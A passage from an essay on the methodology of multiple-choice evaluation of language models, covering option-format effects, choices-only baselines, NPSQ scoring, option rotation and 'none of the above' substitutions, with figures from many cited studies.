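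The choice of format has distorted claims about progress and about what models lack. Meta reported 57.4% on ARC Challenge for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a rise of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran both models and concluded that Meta had switched from scoring the options separately to showing them together. When both models were tested in the same format, Llama 3 led by 11.7 points with the options shown together and by 6.8 with them scored separately. On SIQA, a test about social situations, researchers had taken a large gap between models and people as a sign that models lacked social intelligence. When the options were shown together, the best models scored about 5 points below people.

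Borchmann acknowledges that showing the options may also give the model clues, so the higher score is not necessarily more accurate. But given that higher score, we can't treat the lower one as a measure of what the model doesn't know.

### Practice with the format

Models get better at multiple-choice questions by practising them, even when the practice questions come from other tests. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models and found that those trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older ones trained with the same amount of computation. The researchers then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. Some older models that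 had scored at chance gained more than ten points.

Those practice questions could have taught the older models some facts as well as the format. A second experiment largely avoids this problem because it changes only the format. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the newer models had no significant lead when scored by option text. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions with lettered options, a lead about as large as the one on MMLU appeared. This lead depends on the lettered format, so memorised test questions would be a poor explanation for it.

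Giving all models the same practice before comparing them is fairer, but it requires access to the models' weights and some computing power. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt is easier but less effective. Gu and colleagues use five examples, chosen so that the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to artificial systems in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Hu and Frank cite his paper among other works on how to compare people and machines fairly in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024).

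Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Developmental psychologists call such extra requirements task demands. Task demands are different from difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while putting the same sums into stories adds reading as a task demand.

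Hu and Frank tested whether task demands hurt weak language models more than strong ones. They used 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). One task used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the low-demand version, a model succeeded if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the high-demand version, the model had to respond with 1 or 2 when asked which sentence was more grammatical. Other comparisons were between predicting a word directly and answering a question about the most likely word, and between choosing an answer and writing one.

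Models generally did better on the low-demand versions, and the advantage was larger for smaller models. This interaction with model size was statistically significant in every area tested except one of the four, a set of trick problems such as finding the price of a coat when a chair costs $10 more than the coat and the two together cost $13. The researchers also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through training on two of the tasks and found the same pattern over time, with its abilities showing earlier on the low-demand versions.

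The distinction is easy to abuse, since someone can always say that a failing model had the competence and the test got in the way. The claim deserves weight only if an evaluator can identify the demand that got in the way, remove it, and see the score rise. Even then, the score may have risen because the easier version introduced a shortcut. For example, choosing an answer is less demanding than writing one, but Hu and Frank note that the answer options can contain unintended patterns.

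### A case where the options got in the way

Answer options usually help a model, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test where removing them raised some scores. The test measures theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. In each story, characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave at different times. The questions ask where the object is, where a character thinks it is, or where one character thinks another thinks it is, up to four levels deep. The answer is always a container from the story, so it is easy to grade without options.

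| Model | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.549 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 0.481 | 0.629 |
| Qwen3-8B, non-reasoning mode | 0.557 | 0.510 |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the answer options lead reasoning models (models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering) to try to justify each one instead of following the story. In an example they print, the disorderly reasoning becomes orderly when the options are removed.

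The limit on response length may be a simpler explanation. The study limited most responses to 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on this test were concentrated at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many could be responses that were cut off before an answer. Long lists of options would make that more likely by giving the model more to discuss. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's reasoning at 1,500 tokens and forced it to answer, it scored 0.706 with the options still there, higher than its score without them. Either way, the format hid some of what the models could do, but a cut-off response is a problem with the test settings, not evidence of a shortcut.

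The non-reasoning model's drop from 55.7% with options to 51.0% without them is also weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing could explain most of it. The sample questions have 15 options. A model that could answer 51.0% of the questions without options and guessed at random on the rest would score 51.0 + 49.0/15 ≈ 54.3% with them. It would score higher if it guessed only among containers mentioned in the story.

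These results don't carry over to every subject. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models, mainly on knowledge, mathematics and programming, and found that large reasoning models tended to do better when they could reason about the options. Gong and colleagues found that hiding the options until the model had finished reasoning helped on the container stories but not on two theory-of-mind tests with more open questions, where a sensible answer might not be among the options.

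### What still applies to current models

Most of the evidence on letters and option texts dates from 2024 and concerns base models or early chat models such as Llama 2. Llama 3 70B already scored over 90% when answering by letter, so there is little reason to assume that a large model released in 2026 has trouble with letters. The evidence is still relevant to small models and to models partway through training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later generation of OLMo, still scores each base model by letter and by option text and keeps the better result.

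Reading the first letter's probability is unsuitable for reasoning models because their output starts with reasoning. Misread answers and length limits are more likely problems for these models. Both depend on the evaluator's software and settings, so using a more capable model doesn't remove them.

### A short check before the other tests

The first check is a format control, which uses questions in exactly the same format as the real test but with content so easy that only the format could cause trouble. For the physics test, this could be 40 questions like "Which of these is a colour?", with the options "Tuesday", "blue", "seven" and "bread" and the right answer under each letter ten times. A model that gets 38 right can handle the letters, but one that gets 12 right is close to the 10 expected from guessing, so its physics score is almost no evidence of what it knows about physics. The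 control should use the same instructions, solved examples and length limit as the real test, though easy questions won't show whether long reasoning runs into that limit.

The real questions can then be scored a second way, by option text instead of by letter. Suppose a small model gets 52 of the 200 physics questions right by letter and 90 by option text. The letter score is no better than chance, but the model clearly has some information about the right answers. That information may still come from the wording of the options, which is a reason to run the choices-only test next. Keeping the better of two independent scores raises the threshold for significance on the physics test from 61 right answers to 63.

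The last step is to read the responses that the software marked wrong, beginning with those where it found no letter. Suppose 12 of the physics model's 76 wrong answers have no letter. Eight of them state the right option in words, three stop mid-sentence and one is a refusal. Counting the eight as correct raises the score from 124 to 132 out of 200, or 66%, and the three unfinished ones should be rerun with a higher length limit.

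An evaluator who checks only the rejected answers will miss any that the software wrongly accepted, so they should read a sample of the accepted answers too. For example, a rule that looks for the correct letter at the start of a response would count "A lower pressure makes water boil sooner" as a choice of option A. The evaluator should do the same checks on every altered version of the test. If the software rejects 8 correct answers on the original and 25 on a reworded version, the model's score will fall by 17 even if it answered both equally well.

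## Withholding the question

A model that sees only the answer options of the physics test, and not the questions, should score about 25%, the same as guessing. Evaluators can prompt the tested model with the options alone to see how well it scores. They can also train a classifier on the options to find out whether they contain clues to the right answer, including clues that the tested model never learned.

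### Prompting with the options alone

A choices-only prompt leaves out the question and keeps everything else. For the boiling-point question, the prompt consists of the word "Choices", options A to D and the word "Answer", usually after a few solved examples in the same format. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models this way on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag. Scores were significantly above the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations. The largest gain was on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 70B scored 58.5%, about 33 points above that baseline.

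To find the reason, the researchers tested whether the models had memorised the answers. They showed the question but made the options useless, for example by putting the right answer next to all four letters. Only a model that remembered the letter could do well, and no model clearly did. This test would miss a model that remembered the wording of the right option instead of its letter. The researchers also showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, which suggests that they were comparing the options.

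Answer bias can also push a choices-only score above 25%. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, corrects for this on questions from Ukraine's test for appeal-court judges. The correction takes the share of the model's answers that go to each letter, q, and the share of right answers at that letter, g:

score from habit = q(A)g(A) + q(B)g(B) + q(C)g(C) + q(D)g(D)

On 8,128 of these questions, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% when shown only the answer options. It answered "A" 92% of the time, and A was correct 29% of the time, so picking letters at random at the same rates as the model would score 28.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, while random picks at its rates would score only 25.0%.

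A stricter check moves the right option to each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its score with the right option at a given letter is the rate at which it picks that letter. The four scores must then add up to 100%, so they average 25% however strongly the model prefers one letter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12% with the right option at A and 65% with it at D. Its average across the four letters was 36%, so it was responding to the content of the options as well as to their position.

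### Training a classifier on the options

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question. They used the benchmark's own training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained the model on a random half of the test and scored it on the other half. The last column gives the rescaled scores.

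| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, after training | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 0.19 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMLU-Pro (MMLU with more options) | 10% | 41% | 0.34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 0.66 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% | 0.83 |

On MMMU-Pro, the classifier got about half of the answers right without the question or the image. Training made a large difference on MMLU-Pro, where the same model scored only 23% without training when prompted with the options alone. A low score on a choices-only prompt therefore doesn't show that the options contain no clues.

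Chandak and colleagues treat their results as lower bounds, because a better classifier might find more clues. That is true of the accuracy, but 39% accuracy on MMLU doesn't mean that the options give away the answer to 39% of its questions. A classifier that recognised the right option in 19% of the questions and guessed on the rest would also score 39%. Because MMLU's gain is so small, the majority baseline is also a safer comparison than chance. The tested model may not use the same clues, because the classifier learned from many solved items of the same test, while the model may have seen none.

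### Leaving out an image or a passage

Evaluators can withhold any part of a question that should be needed to answer it. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports scores on RACE, a reading test, with the passages removed but the questions and options left in. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still scored 67.4% without the passages, compared with 96.3% with them.

In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed the images and videos from tests of visual understanding. They divided each test into five parts, trained a language model on the text of four parts and scored it on the fifth, rotating the parts until they had scored every question. They also scored the model before training. The difference between the two scores measures what the model learned from patterns in the test, beyond what it already knew.

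Training raised the score without visual input from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, which has questions about videos of rooms, and from 47.3% to 60.3% on CV-Bench. Some of the patterns in the answers are easy to see. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions was 2. On CV-Bench, 64 questions were about whether a set of books or another object was closer, and the books were closer in 60 of them.

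MMMU, a test that requires a lot of specialist knowledge, gave a different result. Training changed the score by less than a point, yet OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly relied on knowledge from its earlier training. Varying the answers could fix the counting questions but not MMMU, which would need questions that a model can't answer from general knowledge.

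Prompting alone would not have revealed the difference between two of the benchmarks. Before training, the language model scored 24.2% on MMStar, which its designers built to require vision, and 25.5% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

### Shortcut, knowledge or a guess at the question

Chandak and colleagues see high choices-only scores as a fault of the multiple-choice format. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) argue in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that some of this success comes from skills the tests should measure. They gave 12 models only the answer options for 1,000 questions from each of ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

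Reasoning before answering helped less when the question was missing. It improved scores in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models were given the full question, and in 15 when they were given only the options. The researchers read 180 pieces of reasoning on ARC questions from three of the models. Some was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false options, identified what the options had in common or tried to work out the missing question.

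When a model guessed the question and chose the right option, its guess matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU. When it chose a wrong option, the figures were 9% and 13%. Balepur and colleagues take this as a sign that models can go beyond shortcuts by reconstructing a question and then answering it.

But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including planting obvious cues in the options, which the models mentioned in their reasoning. They treat the reasoning as tentative evidence, which seems fair.

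The gap between 83% and 9% has another weakness as evidence. A question made up to fit the right option will often resemble the original, which rarely happens with a wrong option. Suppose a model picks option C of the boiling-point question because that option shares a half with two others, and then makes up a question for it. The model will probably write something about water boiling on a mountain. The match would then be a result of picking the right answer, not the cause.

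*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a tool for checking benchmarks. The tool prompts three models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question doesn't match the original. On TruthfulQA, the choices-only success rate was 83%, but the shortcut rate was 6%. The tool probably misses some shortcuts because the models guess the question after choosing an answer, so 6% is likely too low.

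Knowing the subject can also be enough to pick the right answer without guessing what the question was. One item in the Ukrainian exam asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question. Option B in the boiling-point question, that water always boils at 100 °C, is likewise false whatever the question is.

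Memorising the exam is a less likely explanation for the high scores on the Ukrainian test. Ovcharov hid one distractor at a time and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close to the original wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some of the exam. But they answered those items from the options alone no better than the others.

An item that a model can answer without seeing the question is poor evidence that the model understood the question, even if it used real knowledge to answer. Recognising a true statement may be good enough, though, if the evaluator only wants to know whether the model has learned certain facts.

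### Whether models use the clues when they can see the question

A model that can guess an answer from the options alone may still work it out from the question when given both, so a high choices-only score doesn't show how the model answers the full test. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set of paired questions with the same options but different right answers.

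Balepur and Rudinger give an example of two questions that both offer "the sun" and "the rain" as options, where the sun is the right answer to one and the rain to the other. A model that uses only the content of the options will pick the same one both times and get exactly one question right. They searched six common-sense datasets for pairs in which the right answer to each question was nearly the same as a wrong option in the other. This gave them 820 questions without writing new ones.

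The ranking of 12 models hardly changed between the original questions and the contrast set when the models were shown the questions both times. Models that owed their rank to shortcuts should have dropped on the contrast set. Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. For 12 models, 0.88 means that about 62 of the 66 pairs of models stayed in the same order.

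This is good evidence that shortcuts did not decide the ranking. It is weaker evidence that the models weren't using them, because a shortcut that raised all 12 scores by a similar amount would leave the order unchanged. It is hard to check this by comparing raw scores, because the contrast set has two options per question and the original datasets have up to eight. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and GPT-5.6's results on the Ukrainian exam suggest that newer ones can infer much more from the options.

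### A score for the effect of the question

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, propose a way of scoring answers that isolates the effect of the question. They call it the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ. For an option x, it compares the log-probability that the model gives x with and without the question:

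NPSQ(x) = [ln P(x | question) − ln P(x | no question)] / [−ln P(x | no question)]

If the prompt lists the options, they stay in place both with and without the question. The numerator is the change in an option's log-probability when the question is added. The denominator is the largest possible increase, because a log-probability can't rise above 0. NPSQ is therefore 0 if the question makes no difference, 1 if it makes the option certain, and negative if it makes the option less likely. The option with the highest NPSQ counts as the model's answer.

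The invented probabilities that illustrated option-text scoring for the boiling-point question give these results:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln P with the question | −26.1 | −24.4 | −24.0 | −21.2 |
| ln P without the question | −33.1 | −30.4 | −33.0 | −27.2 |
| NPSQ | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

Plain probability gives D as the answer, while NPSQ gives C, which is correct. D leads C by 5.8 without the question and by 2.8 with it, so the question shifts the scores by 3.0 toward C.

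Cho and colleagues call a model's decision "choice sensitive" when the options contribute more than the question to the top option's lead over the runner-up. In their tests of models from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, roughly 20–40% of decisions were choice sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was roughly 50–60% when the prompt left the options out and the evaluator scored the text of each one separately.

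Much of the effect comes from the length and familiarity of the text, which can just as well lead a model to a wrong answer, so these figures don't mean that models cheat on 20–60% of questions. With Llama 3.1 8B on lettered MMLU questions, about 24% of decisions were choice sensitive, and 14% were both choice sensitive and correct.

NPSQ handles irrelevant text well. When Cho and colleagues replaced one distractor in each HellaSwag question with "Hello, everyone.", scoring by plain probability chose this option for 93% of questions, because the phrase is so common. With NPSQ, fewer than 0.2% of answers changed to it. The advantage was smaller on lettered MMLU questions when the new option was an instruction to ignore the others. Answers switched to that option on 27% of questions with plain scoring and 10% with NPSQ.

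NPSQ has the same drawbacks as other methods that need token probabilities. It also assumes that the options influence the model as strongly with the question as without it. Balepur and Rudinger similarly object to subtracting choices-only accuracy from full accuracy, because a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there.

### The physics test without its questions

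Suppose the physics model gets 84 of the 200 answers right from the options alone, or 42%. That is 34 more than the 50 expected from guessing, or more than five standard deviations. With the questions, it scored 62%. The retained share is

R = (42 − 25) / (62 − 25) = 0.46

It would be wrong to conclude that 46% of the model's above-chance score came from shortcuts. The retained share compares two totals, and the model may have reached the same answer in different ways with and without the question. Comparing the results item by item is more informative:

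| | Right with the question | Wrong with the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from options alone | 64 | 20 | 84 |
| Wrong from options alone | 60 | 56 | 116 |
| Total | 124 | 76 | 200 |

The model got 116 items wrong when it saw only the options. Once it could also see the question, it got 60 of these (52%) right. A model that ignored the question and kept its earlier answers would have got none of them right, so this model does use the questions. It is unclear how it got the other 64 items right.

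Some of the 84 were lucky guesses. If the model recognised the right option in some items and guessed blindly on the rest, it recognised about 45 and guessed about 39 correctly, since 45 + 155/4 ≈ 84. To tell these apart, the evaluator can use a rule from Ovcharov's study. The evaluator gives the model each set of options in eight random orders and flags the item if the model picks the right option at least five times. A model that only guessed would reach five on 2.7% of items, so the rule would wrongly flag about four of the 155.

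The evaluator should also check how often the model picks each letter when the question is withheld. In the earlier example of answer bias, C was the right answer to 70 of the 200 questions. If the model picked C 60% of the time without the question and spread its other answers evenly, it would score about 30% even if it ignored what the choices said. Their content would then account for 12 points of its choices-only score instead of 17.

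### Writing better items

Teachers dealt with guessable questions long before language models existed, and their rules for writing test items address many of the clues. *BenchMarker* uses a list of 19 such rules from medical and other higher education. For example, an item should have one right answer and plausible distractors, and the grammar of the question should fit every option. The right option shouldn't stand out by its length, and writers should avoid vague words such as "mostly".

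Options should also be of the same kind. Balepur and colleagues' study of reasoning includes a question about which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), with the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model no longer found the right answer. This is a single example, but it suggests that reading a model's reasoning can show how to fix a question.

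The boiling-point question has a different fault, since the right option shares its halves with two of the others. Four balanced options would fix that:

> A. It is higher, because the air presses less hard on the water.
>
> B. It is higher, because the air holds less oxygen.
>
> C. It is lower, because the air presses less hard on the water.
>
> D. It is lower, because the air holds less oxygen.

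Every half now appears twice, so counting matches doesn't help. But the distractors no longer include the common belief that water always boils at 100 °C. A clever test-taker could still infer from the mention of thin air that the question is about a high place, and use knowledge of physics to choose C.

Software can check some rules. *EgoTools* (2026), a benchmark about tools in first-person videos, screens its items for near-duplicate options and for right answers that repeat too many words from the question. It also checks the whole test for right answers that are unusually long or appear too often at one position. These checks take little effort, but they find only the clues that a designer has thought of.

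*BenchMarker* uses language models as judges to apply the 19 rules. It also looks for shortcuts and searches the web for copies of each item. The best judge agreed with human labels on shortcuts for 82% of items. However, the human labelers used the same definition as the tool, so this agreement doesn't show that a mismatched question is a reliable sign of a shortcut.

Balepur and colleagues ran the tool on 12 benchmarks and found shortcuts in 31% of the HellaSwag items and 12% of the MMLU items. Removing the items with shortcuts didn't change the ranking of the ten models they tested. Removing items with two or more writing errors moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did. Unclear questions may therefore distort comparisons between models more than shortcuts do, at least by this tool's definition of a shortcut.

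### Why repairs fail

Several benchmarks have corrected versions, but the corrections often leave the problem in place or make it worse. A model could score well on the original TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out among four options. The second version prevents this by offering only one wrong option. Chandak and colleagues' classifier still scored 83% on it without seeing the questions, so there are other ways to tell the true options from the false ones.

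GoldenSwag is a selection of the better items in HellaSwag. Models prompted without the question score lower on it than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher, at 93% compared with 87%. This is probably because people wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which created a difference in style throughout the dataset that remains after the worst items are removed.

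Model-written distractors can create the same problem in a test that people wrote. MMLU-Pro's makers used GPT-4 Turbo to expand MMLU's four options to as many as ten. The added options made the test harder for models, but they also raised the classifier's score from 39% to 41%, even though chance fell from 25% to 10%. According to *BenchMarker*, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that is right rose from 10% to 22%. One item asks how much an atomic number changes. The right answer is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change".

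Asking language models to fix the errors has not worked well either. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to rewrite TruthfulQA items and gave them a list of the writing errors in each. Before the rewrite, 97% of the items had at least two errors, and afterwards 64–68% still did. More than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

An evaluator could instead delete every item that a model can answer without the question. Ovcharov did this for the Ukrainian exam, deleting items that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly in at least five of eight option orders. The filter kept 8,128 of 11,990 items, and Haiku scored 20.4% on them from the options alone. On the same items, also without the questions, GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. The filter removed the clues that Haiku could use but left those that only stronger models could use. Filtering with several models from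 different companies would remove more clues, but a better model might still find some that they missed.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the distractors with true statements of law taken from the right answers to other questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is so far below chance that the options must still give away information about the answer.

Filtering can still help when the clues are simple. Brown and colleagues used hand-written rules to remove 54% of VSI-Bench's questions, such as those where an object's size was close to the average for its type. For a model trained on similar questions, the score without the video fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while the score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. The gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, but removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. Scores on the shorter test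 depend more on the video, though the test also covers a different mix of questions.

The most effective protection may be to write options that mean nothing on their own. In the multiple-choice part of LEXam, a collection of Swiss law exams, the question lists several numbered statements and the options only refer to them, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% without the questions, slightly below chance. With the questions, they scored 80.8% and 64.2%. The physics test could use the same format for questions that involve judging several statements, but it would be an awkward way to ask for a single fact or number.

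## Reordering the options and removing the right one

An evaluator can also keep the question and change the options, either by moving them to new letters or by replacing the right one with "No other option is correct". Replacing the right option tests whether the model can tell that the remaining ones are wrong.

### Four rotations of one question

To rotate the boiling-point question, the evaluator moves the first option to the end and the others up one letter, repeating this until the right option has appeared under every letter. The model answers the four versions separately. The question counts as known only if all four answers are right.

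*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this rule as "CircularEval" for a benchmark of questions about images. In one example, a picture shows four apples and a model has to choose between 4, 3, 2 and 1. It chooses 4 in three orderings of the options but 1 in another, so it fails the question. The evaluator can stop at the first wrong answer, which saves some computation.

A random guesser passes a four-option question with probability (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256. A model that always picks A averages 25% across the four versions but never passes.

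The rule also separates the two invented models that both scored 62% on the physics test. The one that knew 99 answers and guessed blindly on the rest would pass about 99 questions. The one that knew 48 and narrowed each of the other 152 to two options would pass about 48 + 152/16 ≈ 58.

This only works if the model makes a new guess each time. A model that picks the same answer in every version, wherever it appears, will pass whenever that answer happens to be right. After a rotation, option C of the boiling-point question still shares its halves with two other options, so a model that chooses by this overlap would pass. Ovcharov likewise notes that reordering doesn't help when a model can recognise an option as right from the option alone.

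### When the rule is too strict

A model can fail the rule while leaning towards the right answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows this with a small Microsoft model, Phi-3-mini, and a question about which type of energy a radiator gives off. The model answered A in all four versions, so it was right only when "heat" was option A. In the other three, a different wrong option was at A each time, but "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability. If we average each option's probability over the four versions, "heat" is clearly ahead.

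The rotation rule also magnifies occasional slips. A model that knows every answer but gets 2% of its replies wrong will fail about 8% of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 10.8 points lower under this rule than with a single attempt. It declined to answer in 1.8% of cases, often because a question asked it to identify a celebrity, and each refusal failed the whole question. Liu and colleagues estimate that answering those cases correctly would have raised its score on the main test from 74.3% to 76.2%.

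It is therefore worth reporting the average over the rotations next to the pass rate. Suppose the physics model gives these results:

| Right answers out of four | Questions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 92 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0 | 36 |

The average is still 62%, but the model passes only 92 questions, or 46%. The 16 questions with a single miss are worth rechecking before the evaluator counts them as unknown.

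### Letters, positions and ordinary guessing

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 models and showed that scores could depend heavily on which letter marked the right answer. In one experiment, they moved every right answer on MMLU to the same letter. Meta's LLaMA 30B scored 53.1% with the original order, 68.2% with all the right answers at A and 41.2% with all of them at D. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score ranged from 60.9% at D to 74.2% at C.

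A model might favour the letter A itself or whatever comes first. To find out which, Zheng and colleagues measured the standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across the four positions of the right answer. It was 5.5 points with the usual labels, 5.1 with the letters scrambled (so that B might label the first option) and 1.0 with the letters removed. The letters were evidently the main cause in this model. Some other models still favoured certain positions, with no clear pattern.

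Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the answer options in MMLU and counted how many questions each of ten models answered correctly both before and after. By this measure, Llama 3 70B Instruct fell from 80.3% to 75.3%, and Gemma 7B from 51.7% to 38.0%. Gupta and colleagues take the drops as a sign that the models are not robust.

We would expect much of this from guessing. Two blind guesses are both right only once in 16 times, so any model that guesses loses points when it has to be right twice. If Llama 3 70B knew the share of answers given by its rescaled score and guessed the rest, it would get 75.4% right both times, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 39.6% for Gemma. Across the ten models, the measured scores are at most 3.6 points below what this calculation predicts.

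Shuffling can also make a question harder to read. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Rotation disturbs that order less than a full shuffle does. Options like "both A and B" stop making sense when the others move, so evaluators should leave out questions that contain them.

### Newer models

Recent evidence suggests that option order has little effect on the average scores of strong models. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, shuffled the options in six video benchmarks, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's accuracy changed by at most 1.3 points on any of them. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose the first of five answers to questions about escalation 22.1% of the time, compared with 20% for an even spread. This preference is small, though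 statistically significant over 29,580 answers.

The average score can stay the same while answers to individual questions change, because gains and losses cancel out. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tests reasoning models on the American law-school entrance exam. It therefore uses McNemar's test, which compares the number of questions that went from right to wrong after shuffling with the number that went from wrong to right. The test still can't detect changes that balance exactly. Only a question-by-question count, such as the rotation rule, can find those.

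Failing to find a difference is also weaker than showing that there is none. To show that there is none, the evaluator sets a margin in advance, such as two points, and checks that the whole confidence interval lies inside it. Piercy and colleagues ran this check for shuffling the options and for labelling them with numbers instead of letters. Only 9 of their 18 intervals lay inside the margin, and they don't claim to have proved that order is irrelevant.

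Strong models may also look unbiased because the questions are easy for them. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba that tried every order of the options on four commercial models. The study could detect a position effect only where a model's accuracy was roughly 60–95%, since a model that gets nearly everything right has few wrong answers that could reveal a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6's strong preference for D when it couldn't see the questions fits this explanation. The physics model's 62% is within the range where this test can detect an effect.

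### Taking the right option away

An evaluator could replace option C of the boiling-point question with "No other option is correct". A model that knows why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain can then reject D, which gives lack of oxygen as the reason, but one that knows only that the temperature is lower will probably choose it.

Replacing the right answer with "none of the above" works only if every remaining option is wrong, which rules out many questions. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, cite a question about the name for an unborn animal that has developed the basic structure of its kind. Once the right answer, "a fetus", is removed, "an embryo" becomes a reasonable choice. They judged about 73% of MMLU's questions in science, technology and mathematics suitable, but only 50% of those in the social sciences.

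Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a clinician check the altered questions. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a medical benchmark, and replaced each right option with "None of the other answers". The clinician confirmed that this was now the right answer in 68 of them. Six models answered both versions, with instructions to reason first:

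| Model | Original | Right option replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through the medicine should do equally well on both versions, and that the drops suggest pattern matching. The larger drops are too big to be luck. DeepSeek-R1's drop is less certain because it is a net loss of six questions. An exact McNemar test gives p = 0.03 if no question went from wrong to right, but p = 0.07 if one did.

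Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made the same change to 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 questions from an unpublished Spanish university-entrance exam. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%. They interpret the drops as a sign of memorisation, partly because 13 of the 16 models they list lost a smaller share of their accuracy on the English version of the unpublished exam than on MMLU. The losses may also be smaller because the exam's questions suit this change better.

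The MMLU results don't support their expectation that translation, too, would make memorised answers less useful. Of the 16 models, eight lost a larger share in the original English and eight in Spanish.

### Why scores fall

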